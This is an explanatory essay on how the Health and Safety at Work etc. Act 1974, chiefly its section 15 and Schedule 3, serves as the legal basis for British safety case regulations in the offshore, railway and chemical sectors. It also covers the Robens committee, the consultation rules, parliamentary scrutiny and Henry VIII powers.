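# The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 as the legal base for safety case regulations

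## The 1974 Act and the idea of a safety case

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is still the main statute on workplace safety in Great Britain (Brodie, 2025, *Work and Health*). It applies to almost every employer and protects both workers and the public from the risks of work. It is also the legal basis for most of the country's safety case regulations. A safety case is a document in which an operator explains why its operation is safe enough and how it will keep it that way. Companies that run offshore oil and gas installations or gas networks must write one. Large chemical sites produce a near equivalent, the safety report.

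Ministers introduced the safety case duties later, through regulations made under section 15 of the 1974 Act. For chemical sites, they used the Act as it stood. For offshore installations and railways, Parliament widened the Act's purposes before ministers made the detailed rules. Nuclear sites kept their own licensing Act.

### Acts, regulations and enabling powers

An Act of Parliament, also called primary legislation, is a text that both Houses have debated and passed. Regulations are equally binding, and breaking them can be a crime, but a minister makes them and publishes them as a statutory instrument. A minister can do this only if an Act authorises it. The provision that does so is called the enabling power, and it sets out who may make regulations and for what purposes. A court can quash regulations that fall outside that power.

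Regulations are attractive because they can be made faster than a new Act. An Act needs time on the floor of both Houses, which is always short, whereas most regulations take effect without a debate. But Parliament looks at the detail of regulations less closely and normally cannot amend it.

### What the Robens committee found

The section 15 power goes back to a committee of inquiry. In May 1970 Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who had gone on to run the National Coal Board, to lead a review of the whole field of workplace health and safety. Officials in her department had begun work in 1967 on a broader and more enabling replacement for the factory and office statutes, but dropped it when they saw that they were producing the same kind of law again (Ashton, 2022, *Reflections on Robens*).

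The committee reported in 1972, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work and half a million were being injured. In *Safety and Health at Work*, Robens and colleagues (1972) thought the amount of law might be doing more harm than good. They counted nine groups of statutes, covering workplaces and hazards such as factories, mines, farms, explosives and nuclear installations, with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. Cullen (1996), the Scottish judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, put the number of individual Acts at 30 in *The Development of Safety Legislation*. In England, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared the work of administering these laws, and local authorities also did much of it. Yet the committee cited an official estimate that five million people worked in places not covered by any safety statute, including schools and hospitals.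 The historian Christopher Sirrs, in *Accidents and Apathy*, gives a higher figure of 8 million, from a later official report.

Overlaps in the law caused practical problems. At Dudgeons Wharf, where contractors were to demolish some empty oil tanks, a factory inspector could not tell whether the site came under the Factories Act or the construction regulations, so he referred the question to his superior. Nobody had settled it two weeks later, when there was an explosion at the site. The committee complained that officials had to sort out jurisdiction when the useful question was who knew most about the danger. It did not suggest that the legal confusion caused the explosion.

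The law was also slow to change. Rules for making felt hats (1902) and for cutting files by hand (1903) were still in force. The Chemical Works Regulations dated from 1922, long before anyone built petrochemical plants on the modern scale. A new regulation under the factory and office statutes took five years on average to get from first draft to final form, and one took fifteen. The Robens committee traced much of the delay to the consultation rules in those statutes. A minister had to publish a draft, and had to hold a public inquiry if the draft met a "general objection", so departments held repeated talks to prevent objections.

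Divided responsibility made this worse, and the committee gave an example involving major hazards. It was widely accepted that the controls on explosives and petrol should also cover liquefied petroleum gas, ammonium nitrate and several other substances at least as dangerous. But extending them would cut across the Factories Act, which a different department was responsible for. Officials from the departments concerned had been studying how to control these substances since 1968 and, as far as the committee knew, had reached no firm conclusion.

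### One Act, with regulations and codes beneath it

The committee proposed a single statute, "primarily enabling in character". Parliament would put into it only what seldom needs changing: the basic duties of employers and employees, a new national authority, offences and penalties, and a general power to make regulations on any matter affecting people's safety at work, or the public's safety in related matters. The detail would go into regulations and codes, which are easier to amend. The committee wanted regulations to state the objective, where practicable, and leave the method to a code. It also wanted regulators to consider whether a voluntary code would be enough before making any regulation. A simple duty to consult the appropriate organisations would replace the old procedure.

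Robens and colleagues conceded that their proposals meant "some degree of recession from direct Parliamentary control". Much of what had stood in Acts would now come before Parliament only under the negative procedure, in which regulations stand unless either House votes to annul them within a set period. They thought this unavoidable because Parliament did not have the time to debate and amend safety rules in bulk. They wanted the unified system to include the nuclear installations Acts and, perhaps at a second stage, the 1971 Act on offshore installations. Offshore law was brought into the system twenty years later, but nuclear licensing still has its own Act.

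Critics attacked both the committee's claim that apathy was the most important single reason for accidents and its call for more self-regulation by industry. In Sirrs's account of the main criticisms, Robert Baldwin thought the committee almost starry-eyed about rules and enforcement, while Steve Tombs and David Whyte argued that the model collapses once one partner stops doing its part, for instance if budget cuts keep inspectors from enforcing the law. Their argument applies somewhat strongly to safety cases, which are worth little if nobody competent reads them. It is a weaker objection to an enabling Act itself, since a minister can use the same power to make strict or lax regulations.

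### The layers of the Act

Parliament passed the Act in July 1974 and kept the main features of the committee's design. It split the proposed national authority into the Health and Safety Commission, which proposed regulations, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces them. The two merged in 2008 under the Executive's name.

The general duties in sections 2 to 9 of the 1974 Act are at the top of the structure. Section 2 requires every employer to protect the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 creates a similar duty towards anyone else the work may affect, such as the neighbours of a chemical works. Sections 4 to 6 cover people who control premises and people who make or supply articles and substances for use at work. Section 7 places duties on employees. Section 8 forbids interference with safety equipment,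 and section 9 stops employers from charging employees for certain things the law requires employers to provide.

"So far as is reasonably practicable" means that the duty-holder must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Cullen traces the test to Lord Justice Asquith's opinion in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. The burden of proof stays with the duty-holder, as Barrell, then head of HSE's offshore division, reminded the oil industry in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* in 1992.

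The next level is health and safety regulations, which include the safety case regimes. The Secretary of State makes these regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act, and each set must serve at least one of the Act's general purposes. The purposes in section 1(1) are to secure the health, safety and welfare of people at work, to protect others against risks from that work, and to control explosive, highly flammable and otherwise dangerous substances. (Parliament originally included the control of harmful emissions into the air, but later repealed that item.) Regulations may be stricter than the general duties.

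Approved codes of practice rank below the regulations. Under section 16, HSE may approve a code that gives practical guidance on the duties or the regulations, after consultation and with the Secretary of State's consent. Under section 17, failing to follow a code is not in itself an offence. But if the prosecution proves that a defendant failed to follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat breach of the corresponding duty or regulation as proved unless it is satisfied that the defendant complied with that duty or regulation in some other way.

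The lowest layer is ordinary guidance, published in leaflets, books and web pages. HSE describes it as advice to help people understand and comply with the law, and section 17 does not apply to it.

In practice the layers have become less distinct. The committee had expected industry and independent bodies to write many of the codes, but according to Cullen, the Commission produced almost all of them itself, and consulting on a code became much like consulting on a regulation. He quotes a trade union official's worry that "all the rules rise up a tier".

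Section 1(2) of the Act also directs ministers to use the regulation-making power so that the earlier enactments listed in Schedule 1 can be "progressively replaced by a system of regulations and approved codes of practice". The new system must maintain or improve the standards those enactments set. The enactments are among the Act's "existing statutory provisions", which health and safety regulations can repeal or modify. Replacement progressed slowly. Cullen cites the Commission's review of May 1994, which still found 28 Acts and 367 sets of regulations, though the second figure presumably includes many new sets. By then European directives were taking up much of the Commission's time.

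### How a safety case differs from a technical rule

In 1862, the beam of a pumping engine snapped at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the mine's only shaft. The shaft was also the only source of air, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, Parliament required every seam in a mine to have at least two shafts or outlets. Cullen opens his lecture with this rule because it is such a clear example of the old method of regulation. It requires one precaution in every mine, and an inspector can check compliance by counting the shafts or outlets.

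Safety case regulations leave the choice of precautions largely to the operator, who has to work out what could go wrong at its installation, decide what to do about it and explain its reasoning to the regulator. Under the offshore regulations of 1992, as Barrell described them, the operator had to demonstrate that it had identified every hazard capable of causing a major accident, had evaluated the risks, and had reduced them, or would reduce them, to the lowest level reasonably practicable. It also had to show that its management system was adequate to ensure compliance with safety law and that it had arranged for audits of that system.

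The argument for working this way is that large accidents often come from several factors coinciding, and the same combination is unlikely to recur, so a rule against the last disaster may do little to prevent the next one. Cullen grants that this approach loses some advantages of specific rules, which let people know what the law requires and make it easier for inspectors to detect breaches and treat like cases alike. Safety case regulations can still be quite detailed about the steps of the analysis, which Cullen distinguishes from prescribing the safety measures themselves. Technical rules also remain alongside them where a legislator thinks only one solution is acceptable. After Piper Alpha, for example, ministers made strict rules on emergency shutdown valves for offshore platforms.

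Regimes differ in what the regulator does with the document. The offshore regulations of 1992 made it unlawful to operate without acceptance, a formal notice that HSE was satisfied with the safety case. The 1984 regulations for chemical sites did not require acceptance, although HSE could keep demanding improvements until it was satisfied with the information. (Cullen also calls the chemical-site document a safety case; Barrell calls it a safety report, which is now the usual name.) Offshore, an operator could also be prosecuted for failing to follow the procedures in its own safety case, an arrangement Cullen called "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

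### Acts and regulations, 1965 to the present

| Year | Act or statutory instrument |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Nuclear Installations Act |
| 1971 | Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act |
| 1974 | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act |
| 1982 | Notification of Installations Handling Hazardous Substances Regulations |
| 1984 | Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations |
| 1992 | Offshore Safety Act |
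| 1992 | Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations |
| 1993 | Railways Act |
| 1994 | Railways (Safety Case) Regulations |
| 1996 | Gas Safety (Management) Regulations |
| 1999 | Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations |
| 2000 | Railways (Safety Case) Regulations |
| 2005 | Railways Act |
| 2005 | Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations |
| 2006 | Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations |
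| 2008 | Legislative Reform (Health and Safety Executive) Order |
| 2013 | Energy Act |
| 2015 | Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations |
| 2015 | Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations |
| 2022 | Building Safety Act |

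## What section 15 and Schedule 3 allow regulations to do

### The general purposes

Section 15(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets the Secretary of State make regulations "for any of the general purposes" of Part I, the part of the Act on safety at work. It names no industries or hazards, so regulations can cover any subject that serves those purposes, subject to the consultation rules in section 50. The original Act excluded matters that related only to farming, but an Act of 1975 removed that exception. Since 2014, however, ministers have been unable to use the power for nuclear safety purposes.

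Section 1(1) of the 1974 Act lists three remaining purposes: (a) protecting people at work, (b) protecting everyone else against risks from what people do at work, and (c) controlling dangerous substances, which includes stopping anyone from acquiring or possessing them unlawfully. Purpose (d), on emissions, ceased to apply in England and Wales in 1996 and in Scotland in 2015.

Purpose (b) covers risks from what workers do, such as a train driver passing a signal at danger. Under section 1(3), it also covers risks from the way an organisation conducts its undertaking, the plant and substances it uses, and the condition of its premises. The risk from a gas tank that corrodes while nobody is working near it is therefore covered. Safety cases depend on this wide reading because much of what an operator has to write about is equipment and management.

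Parliament can add to the 1974 Act's general purposes for a particular industry, as it did in section 1 of the Offshore Safety Act 1992. Ministers can then make regulations under section 15 for the added purposes as they can for the original ones.

### Schedule 3

Section 15(2) allows regulations to deal with any of the matters in Schedule 3 for any of the general purposes. It begins "without prejudice to the generality of" subsection (1), so the examples in the schedule do not narrow the main power. A minister can therefore regulate something that Schedule 3 does not mention, as long as the rule serves a general purpose. Regulations on a subject that the schedule does mention must also serve a general purpose. For instance, paragraph 17 covers the management of animals, but a minister could not use it purely for the animals' own welfare.

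Schedule 3 to the 1974 Act has 22 paragraphs on what regulations may cover and a final one on interpretation. Some are very broad. Paragraph 1(1)(c) covers regulating or prohibiting "the carrying out of any operation", and paragraph 9 covers any matter that affects the conditions in which people work. Others are narrow, such as paragraph 19, which allows a power to search people for articles likely to cause a fire or explosion. Under paragraph 23(2), the mention of a specific matter, such as ventilation or noise, does not limit a more general heading that would also include it.

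No paragraph of Schedule 3 mentions a safety case. Paragraph 15(2) comes fairly close, since it lets regulations empower inspectors to demand written particulars of the measures someone proposes to take to comply with the law. Paragraph 21 is closer. Where circumstances vary so much that each case needs special provision, it lets regulations require employers to write their own safety rules and let someone else order changes to them. A safety case regime similarly requires an operator to write down its procedures and follow them. But ministers did not rely on paragraph 21 for the railway regulations of 1994, the offshore regulations of 2005 or the major-hazard regulations of 2015. They used more ordinary parts of the schedule and other powers in section 15.

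### The tools in section 15

Section 15(3)(a) allows regulations to repeal or modify the existing statutory provisions, which are mostly the older laws listed in Schedule 1 to the 1974 Act and the rules made under them. The list includes most of the Explosives Act 1875, the Mines and Quarries Act 1954 and the Factories Act 1961, and the whole of the Offices, Shops and Railway Premises Act 1963. A minister can therefore repeal sections of an Act of Parliament without a new Act. Regulations also removed the Anthrax Prevention Act 1919 from the list in 2005 and, for Great Britain, the Celluloid and Cinematograph Film Act 1922 in 2013.

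Under section 15(3)(b), regulations may also exclude or modify the general duties in sections 2 to 9 for a particular class of case. This power is considerable because those duties are the core of the Act. Ministers did not cite it for any of the three safety case regimes compared below.

Section 15(3)(c) lets regulations name the body that enforces the law. For example, regulation 27(5) of the *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the current rules for chemical sites, makes HSE the enforcing authority at these sites, except at nuclear establishments, where it is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). This overrides the general regulations that allocate workplaces among enforcing authorities.

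Section 15(4)(a) is probably the most useful provision for safety cases. It allows regulations to make a requirement depend on the approval of HSE (originally the Commission) "or any other specified body or person". Without it, an operator might argue that the minister had to decide what counted as safe enough and could not leave that judgement to a regulator. Section 15(4)(b) lets regulations refer to a document as revised from time to time, which avoids amending the regulations whenever a technical standard changes.

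Under section 15(5), regulations can either contain an exemption (paragraph (a)) or authorise someone to grant exemptions later (paragraph (b)). Either kind can have conditions and a time limit. Exemptions can apply to requirements in any of the relevant statutory provisions, so a minister can use one set of regulations to exempt people from requirements in another.

Under section 15(6), regulations may specify who commits the offence when someone breaks a rule, and may create defences. They may also rule out trial on indictment, the procedure for more serious cases, and restrict the punishment, but not the maximum fine on indictment. Nothing in section 15 allows a minister to raise a maximum penalty. The maximums are in Schedule 3A, and section 33(3) makes them subject only to the restrictions that section 15(6) permits.

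Under section 15(8), regulations can apply to a single case, for example to "particular premises", so in principle a minister could write safety case regulations for one refinery. Under section 15(7), they can treat an offence as having taken place somewhere other than where it did, so that a given court or enforcing authority can deal with it.

### What regulations inherit from the Act

The 1974 Act has a single enforcement system for the "relevant statutory provisions". Section 53 defines these as Part I of the Act, all health and safety regulations, and the existing statutory provisions. Any new regulations under section 15 therefore come within the system, and the minister does not have to create inspectors or offences for them.

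Section 20 of the 1974 Act gives inspectors powers to carry into effect any relevant statutory provision within the field of the authority that appointed them. They can enter premises at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous. They can also require people to answer questions. HSE's *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers* covers other powers, such as obtaining documents (including documents from computers), taking samples, taking possession of articles and substances, and ordering people to leave things undisturbed. HSE's booklet *Warranted powers of HSE inspectors* (2022) lists these powers together with those in "any health and safety regulation", so new regulations can add to them.

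An inspector who thinks someone is breaking a relevant statutory provision can serve an improvement notice under section 21, which requires the person to fix the breach by a certain date. A prohibition notice under section 22 stops an activity that, in the inspector's opinion, involves a risk of serious personal injury. It can take effect at once, and the inspector does not have to identify a breach of the law. An employment tribunal hears appeals against both kinds of notice. HSE therefore does not have to go to court before ordering an operator to resume a safety case procedure that it has stopped following.

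Section 33 makes it an offence to contravene health and safety regulations or a requirement imposed under them, including a condition attached to a licence, approval or exemption. It is also an offence to disobey an improvement or prohibition notice, or to obstruct an inspector intentionally. Section 33(1)(k) matters especially where a regulator relies on what operators write. It prohibits knowingly or recklessly making a false statement when supplying information that the relevant statutory provisions require. An operator that invented test results for its safety case would commit this offence even if the plant turned out to be safe.

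The *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* contain no clause on inspectors, notices or maximum penalties, because the Act already covered all three.

Ministers made the 2015 major-hazard regulations partly under the European Communities Act 1972, which allowed them to implement European directives by regulation. Rules that rested on that Act alone would not have been health and safety regulations. Regulation 27 therefore applies most of the enforcement sections of the 1974 Act to the 2015 regulations "as if they were health and safety regulations", to the extent that those sections would not apply anyway. Environment agency staff, who are not inspectors under the 1974 Act, may also serve improvement notices for breaches of the 2015 regulations.

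### The powers behind three safety case regimes

A statutory instrument normally begins with a recital, which lists the powers under which the minister makes it. The recital in the 1994 railway regulations cites five parts of section 15 and five items in Schedule 3. It does not link each power to a particular regulation, so the matching in the table below is an inference from the wording of both.

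An infrastructure controller, meaning whoever controlled the track and signalling, could not let anyone use them for trains or stations until HSE had accepted its safety case. Train and station operators also needed accepted safety cases, but often the infrastructure controller, not HSE, accepted them. Every operator then had to follow the procedures in its own safety case.

| Power recited in 1994 | What it allows | Where the regulations seem to use it |
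|---|---|---|
| Section 15(1) | Regulations for a general purpose | The regulations as a whole |
| Section 15(2) | Provision on the matters in Schedule 3 | The regulations as a whole |
| Section 15(4)(a) | Requirements that depend on a named person's approval | Acceptance of safety cases by HSE or an infrastructure controller (regulations 3 to 5) |
| Section 15(5)(b) | Exemptions granted by a named person | Exemption certificates from HSE or, for national security, the defence secretary (regulation 11) |
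| Section 15(6)(b) | Defences | Two defences for an operator that did not follow its safety case (regulation 7(2)) |
| Schedule 3, paragraph 1(1)(c) | Regulating or prohibiting a process or operation | The ban on operating without an accepted safety case (regulations 3 to 5) |
| Schedule 3, paragraph 8(1) | Arrangements to secure people's health | The duty to follow the arrangements in the safety case, such as those for emergencies (regulation 7(1)) |
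| Schedule 3, paragraph 9 | Conditions in which people work | Procedures for managing contractors' work and for the design of premises and plant (Schedule 1 to the regulations) |
| Schedule 3, paragraph 15(1) | Notifying certain people of certain matters | Sending safety cases and revisions to HSE or the infrastructure controller (regulations 6 and 9) |
| Schedule 3, paragraph 16 | Keeping records and documents | Keeping the current safety case, and keeping audit reports for three years (regulation 9) |

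Most of these matches are close. HSE's exemption certificates almost certainly rest on section 15(5)(b), and the defences clearly fall under section 15(6)(b). One defence applied where following the procedure would have been against the interests of people's health and safety and there was no time to revise the document. The other applied where somebody else had failed to co-operate and the operator had taken all reasonable precautions. Paragraphs 8(1) and 9 are harder to match, and the drafter may have included them as a precaution.

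The recital also cites section 82(3)(a), which permits transitional provisions, among other things. Ministers evidently used it to give existing operators two years to obtain acceptance. They cited the European Communities Act 1972 as well, because the regulations replaced earlier rules that implemented a 1991 directive.

The next table sets these powers beside those for the *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* and the major-hazard regulations of 2015.

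| Power | Railways 1994 | Offshore 2005 | Major hazards 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 15(1) and (2): general power and Schedule 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 15(3)(a): repeal or modify older laws | No | Yes | Yes |
| Section 15(3)(c): name the enforcer | No | No | Yes |
| Section 15(4)(a): approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 15(5): exemptions | (b) | (b) | (a) |
| Section 15(6): defences and penalties | (b) | (b) | (d) |
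| Section 15(8): particular cases | No | No | Yes |
| Paragraph 1(1): plant, substances and operations | (c) only | (c) only | All |
| Paragraph 1(2): design, testing and upkeep of plant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paragraph 4: licences, consents and approvals | No | No | No |
| Paragraph 8(1): arrangements for health | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paragraph 9: working conditions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paragraph 14: instruction, training and supervision | No | Yes | No |
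| Paragraph 15: notification | (1) only | (1) only | All |
| Paragraph 16: records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paragraph 20: action after an accident | No | No | Yes |
| Other sections of the 1974 Act | 82(3)(a) | 82(3)(a) | 43(2), (3), (4) and (6), 80(1), 82(3)(a) |
| Other Acts | European Communities Act 1972 | Offshore Safety Act 1992 | European Communities Act 1972 |

Many of the differences follow from what each regime requires. The offshore regulations require independent and competent people to examine the parts of an installation whose failure could cause a major accident, which fits paragraph 1(2) on the testing and inspection of plant. The 2015 regulations require an operator to report a major accident and explain how it will prevent another, which explains the use of paragraph 20. They also require operators to pay fees, which section 43 covers.

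It is less obvious why the 2005 offshore regulations cite section 15(3)(a), since replacing the 1992 safety case regulations did not require it. They probably cite it because they also amended the 1989 rules on offshore safety representatives, which predate the transfer of offshore law into the 1974 Act's system.

A recital can still omit powers that the regulations appear to use. The 2015 regulations let the regulators exempt a local authority from preparing an emergency plan, which looks like a use of section 15(5)(b), but the recital cites section 15(5)(a) and not 15(5)(b). The 2005 regulations refer to government guidance notes as "revised or reissued from time to time" without citing section 15(4)(b), which covers such references.

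### Approval in place of a licence

Ministers did not cite paragraph 4 of Schedule 3 for any of the three safety case regimes, and they gave no reason in the instruments. The paragraph seems the natural basis for such a regime, because it allows regulations to prohibit an activity except under a licence, or "except with the consent or approval of a specified authority". An offshore operator is in much that position, since it may not start production until HSE accepts its safety case.

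The powers they did cite produce a similar result in two steps. Paragraph 1(1)(c) allows regulations to prohibit the operation unless certain requirements are met, and section 15(4)(a) allows one of those requirements to be someone's approval. The operation is therefore prohibited until the safety case is accepted, and an operator that starts without acceptance commits an offence under section 33.

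In this arrangement, the regulator approves a document. HSE accepted a railway safety case by giving notice that it was "satisfied with the case for health and safety" in it, and did not issue a licence with terms of its own. The operator wrote the detailed procedures and then had a duty to follow them. Under a licence, the regulator can instead write the conditions itself, and paragraph 4(2) expressly covers varying and revoking them.

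Section 15(4)(a) also allows approval by any specified body or person, whereas paragraph 4 refers to "a specified authority". This wider wording suited the railway regulations, under which one company could accept another's safety case. A court might have agreed that an infrastructure controller was an authority, but section 15(4)(a) made it unnecessary to decide.

Licences and safety cases also differ on appeals. Section 44 of the 1974 Act gives anyone aggrieved by a licensing decision a right of appeal to the Secretary of State. It covers refusals, conditions and revocations, but only for licences, so a company whose safety case HSE rejects can appeal only if the regulations provide for it. The offshore regulations of 2005 set out a full procedure, in which a person appointed by the Secretary of State decides the appeal, with a private hearing if either side wants one. HSE's decision stands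 in the meantime. Under the 1994 railway regulations, an operator turned down by an infrastructure controller could submit its safety case to the Secretary of State, but an operator turned down by HSE had no equivalent right.

The distinction has limited practical and legal importance. Under the 2005 regulations, HSE could direct an operator to revise its safety case. If HSE did not accept the revisions, it could suspend the safety case, and the installation then had to stop operating. For the company, this would be much like losing a licence. The omission of paragraph 4 does not put the regulations in legal doubt, because Schedule 3 only illustrates the main power and the other provisions cited cover the same matters.

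Ministers can cite section 15(4)(a) when making regulations that do not require formal acceptance of a safety report. They did so in 2015 for chemical sites. The operator of a new site must wait for the regulators' conclusions on its safety report before starting construction or operation, but does not need their formal acceptance. The citation may relate to smaller permissions in the same regulations, such as permission to rely on information in another document.

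### Where the power stops

The most important limit is that regulations must serve one of the Act's general purposes, so a minister cannot use section 15 to make trains punctual or gas cheap. It is less clear whether section 15 covers environmental harm. The 2015 regulations define a major accident to include serious danger to the environment, so a spill that badly pollutes a river could qualify even if it endangers nobody's health. Purposes (a) and (b) do not cover such a spill. Purpose (c) might, because it concerns the control of dangerous substances and does not mention people. Ministers did not rely on the 1974 Act alone, however, and the European Communities Act 1972 presumably supported the environmental duties. Parliament has since repealed that Act, so a minister adding similar duties today would have to fit them within purpose (c) or find another enabling power.

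The power to repeal older law covers only existing statutory provisions. Schedule 1, which lists the Acts concerned, often includes only part of an Act. For example, it lists the Factories Act 1961 except for section 135, and only one paragraph of the Radioactive Substances Act 1948. A minister who wants to replace an unlisted law generally needs Parliament to add it to the list, as later Acts have done for some industries. Section 80(1) softens this rule by giving ministers a separate power to repeal or modify other legislation, but only where that is expedient in connection with Part I. This helps with consequential changes when a new regime is introduced, and ministers cited it in 2015 to update references in other regulations.

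The last limit is geographic, as the Act covers Great Britain and, apart from a few provisions such as those on banning imports, does not extend to Northern Ireland. Under section 84(3), the Crown can apply the Act elsewhere by Order in Council, which is legislation that ministers prepare and the monarch approves at a Privy Council meeting. Such an Order can cover foreign companies and people who are not British subjects, and it can give British courts jurisdiction over offences abroad. Either House of Parliament can annul it. Ministers have prepared a series of these Orders since at least 1989, including one made in February 2013.

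Under section 15(9), health and safety regulations do not apply to offshore installations, vessels, hovercraft or aircraft in flight outside Great Britain, or to people working there on submarine cables and pipelines, unless the regulations expressly provide for it. This is true even where an Order has applied section 15 outside Great Britain. The offshore regulations of 2005 therefore needed regulation 4, which applies them outside Great Britain to the extent that an Order of 2001 had already applied the Act there. Without regulation 4, an oil platform in the North Sea would have been subject to the Act's general duties but would not have needed a safety case under the regulations.

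## How the regulations are proposed, consulted on and checked

Ministers write health and safety regulations, usually from proposals that HSE sends them. Parliament can reject the regulations but cannot amend them. Sections 50 and 82 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* set out the procedure. For most industries, it is the same whether a minister is correcting a cross-reference or creating a new safety case regime.

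### From proposal to signature

If HSE wanted to make the operators of large battery storage sites write safety reports, section 50(3) would require it to consult ONR and any government department or other body it considers appropriate before submitting the proposal to the Secretary of State. The Secretary of State can also direct it to consult others. The subsection does not mention employers, trade unions or the public, so HSE has a good deal of discretion over whom to consult. It does not have to publish a draft or hold a public inquiry, which the Robens committee blamed for long delays under the older statutes.

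If ONR comments on the proposal, HSE must send those comments to the Secretary of State, together with any reply HSE gave. HSE does not have to pass on comments from other consultees, such as fire services or battery companies, although they can write to the Secretary of State themselves.

The minister can then adopt the proposal as it stands, or change it after consulting HSE and ONR. Section 50 does not require the minister to consult anyone else about the changes, so the minister could leave out a duty that the fire services had argued for without warning them. A minister can also make regulations that HSE never proposed, after consulting HSE, ONR and any other bodies the minister considers appropriate. HSE cannot veto regulations or force a minister to act on its proposals.

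The rules differ for regulations on fees and on railway safety. HSE can propose fees regulations under section 43(2) without consulting anyone. Section 50(1) has not applied to railway safety since April 2006, and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the railway safety regulator, makes the proposals.

### The Commission's members and the merger of 2008

Until 2008 the Commission consulted on and proposed regulations, and employers and unions both had seats on it. Under section 10 of the original Act, the Secretary of State appointed a chair and six to nine other members, and had to consult employers' organisations about three of them and employees' organisations about another three. In practice the Confederation of British Industry and the Trades Union Congress put forward names for those seats. A Commission proposal therefore probably had some support from both employers and unions, which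 would have made it harder for a minister to ignore. The original Executive, a separate body of three people, ran the inspectorates and enforced the law.

On 1 April 2008 ministers abolished the Health and Safety Commission and the old Executive and created a new Health and Safety Executive (HSE) with a larger board. The Secretary of State still consults employers' organisations about three members and employees' organisations about three others. The merger ended the formal separation between the body that proposed the rules and the body that enforced them. This is an advantage because inspectors know which rules work, but it also means that HSE proposes the extent of its own powers. The minister kept the same three options under section 50, with the Executive replacing the Commission.

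### What Parliament can do

Under section 82(3) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the battery regulations would follow the negative procedure. They become law when the minister signs them. The minister then lays them before both Houses, and either House can annul them within 40 days, not counting long recesses. The regulations can come into force during that period, so an operator may have to comply before it ends.

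Two parliamentary committees examine the instrument. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments looks for legal and technical faults, and the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee of the House of Lords considers the policy. They can draw attention to a problem but cannot correct it.

The main alternative is the affirmative procedure, under which both Houses must normally approve regulations before a minister can make them. The 1974 Act requires this for regulations under section 3(2), which specify the self-employed people who have a duty to protect others, and for the first regulations under section 43A, on the railway safety levy. Regulations under section 15 do not need a vote, so ministers did not need Parliament's approval to make it a crime to run trains without an accepted safety case.

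Parliament cannot amend regulations under either procedure, with rare exceptions in other Acts, such as the Census Act 1920. Members who dislike one clause must vote against the whole instrument or let it pass, and they nearly always let it pass. According to the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied?* (2021), the Lords had defeated the government on only six motions, concerning five instruments, since 1968. Members can also pass a "regret motion", but the regulations still take effect.

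Even a successful vote against a statutory instrument may achieve little. The Lords rejected an order on sanctions against Southern Rhodesia in 1968 and approved an almost identical one some weeks later, according to the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Government by Diktat* (2021). In October 2015 they voted to delay cuts to tax credits, by 307 to 277 on one motion and 289 to 272 on another. In response, the government set up a review of the Lords' powers over such instruments. It did not legislate to reduce those powers, but warned that it would be prepared to act if the Lords challenged the Commons again.

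### Section 80 and Henry VIII powers

A Henry VIII power allows a minister to amend or repeal an Act of Parliament, or otherwise alter its effect, by regulations. It is named after the king whose Statute of Proclamations of 1539 gave royal proclamations the force of law. Section 15 contains two such powers, one to repeal older safety Acts and one to modify the general duties. Section 80 contains a third, for laws outside the relevant statutory provisions. If an Act of 1960 gave councils a power that clashed with the new battery regulations, the minister could use section 80(1) to remove that power without a new Act.

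Section 80 covers anything in an Act passed before the 1974 Act or in the same parliamentary session, and any instrument of a legislative character made under an Act before the 1974 Act was passed. It covers later laws only where they apply, exclude or refer to the relevant statutory provisions, with a small exception for some older employment law that Parliament has since re-enacted. A minister therefore could not use section 80 to rewrite a planning Act of 2020 that did not mention health and safety law.

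Section 80 has a looser procedure than section 15. Section 50 does not apply, because section 80 is outside Part I. The minister must consult "such bodies as appear to him to be appropriate", and the section does not name HSE. Regulations under section 80 also follow the negative procedure.

This falls short of what Lords committees now expect. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee accepts that Henry VIII powers are sometimes appropriate, but thinks that regulations made under them should normally need the approval of both Houses. *House of Lords Constitution Committee reports on Delegated Powers* (Public Law for Everyone, 2018) describes how the Constitution Committee called such powers "a departure from constitutional principle" and wanted ministers to justify them fully, including the specific purpose of each one. The power to repeal older safety Acts has a specific purpose,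 since section 1(2) directs ministers to replace those Acts with something at least as good. Section 80 also has a purpose, tidying up other laws, but its test is loose because the minister need only think a change "expedient".

Ministers merged the Commission and the Executive in 2008 using a Henry VIII power in the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006. They made an order under that power to rewrite the parts of the 1974 Act on the two bodies. The 2006 Act provides for closer scrutiny than section 80 does, including a procedure in which ministers lay a draft, wait for comments from Parliament and may then lay a revised version.

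### The objection to wide powers

*Democracy Denied?* and *Government by Diktat* came out on the same day in November 2021. The two committees had worked together because they thought that power had been moving from Parliament to ministers for years, and that Brexit and the pandemic had sped this up. Most of their examples came from recent bills, but their argument is serious and also applies to the 1974 Act.

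Parliament examines a rule less closely when the government puts it in regulations rather than a bill. Each House debates regulations once at most, and usually not at all. With a bill, members of both Houses can examine the text line by line, propose changes and force ministers to defend it over several stages, and the Houses must then agree on a text. Regulations are often the law that affects people most directly, and breaking them can lead to prison. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee believes the public would be "astonished" to learn how much law passes without effective scrutiny.

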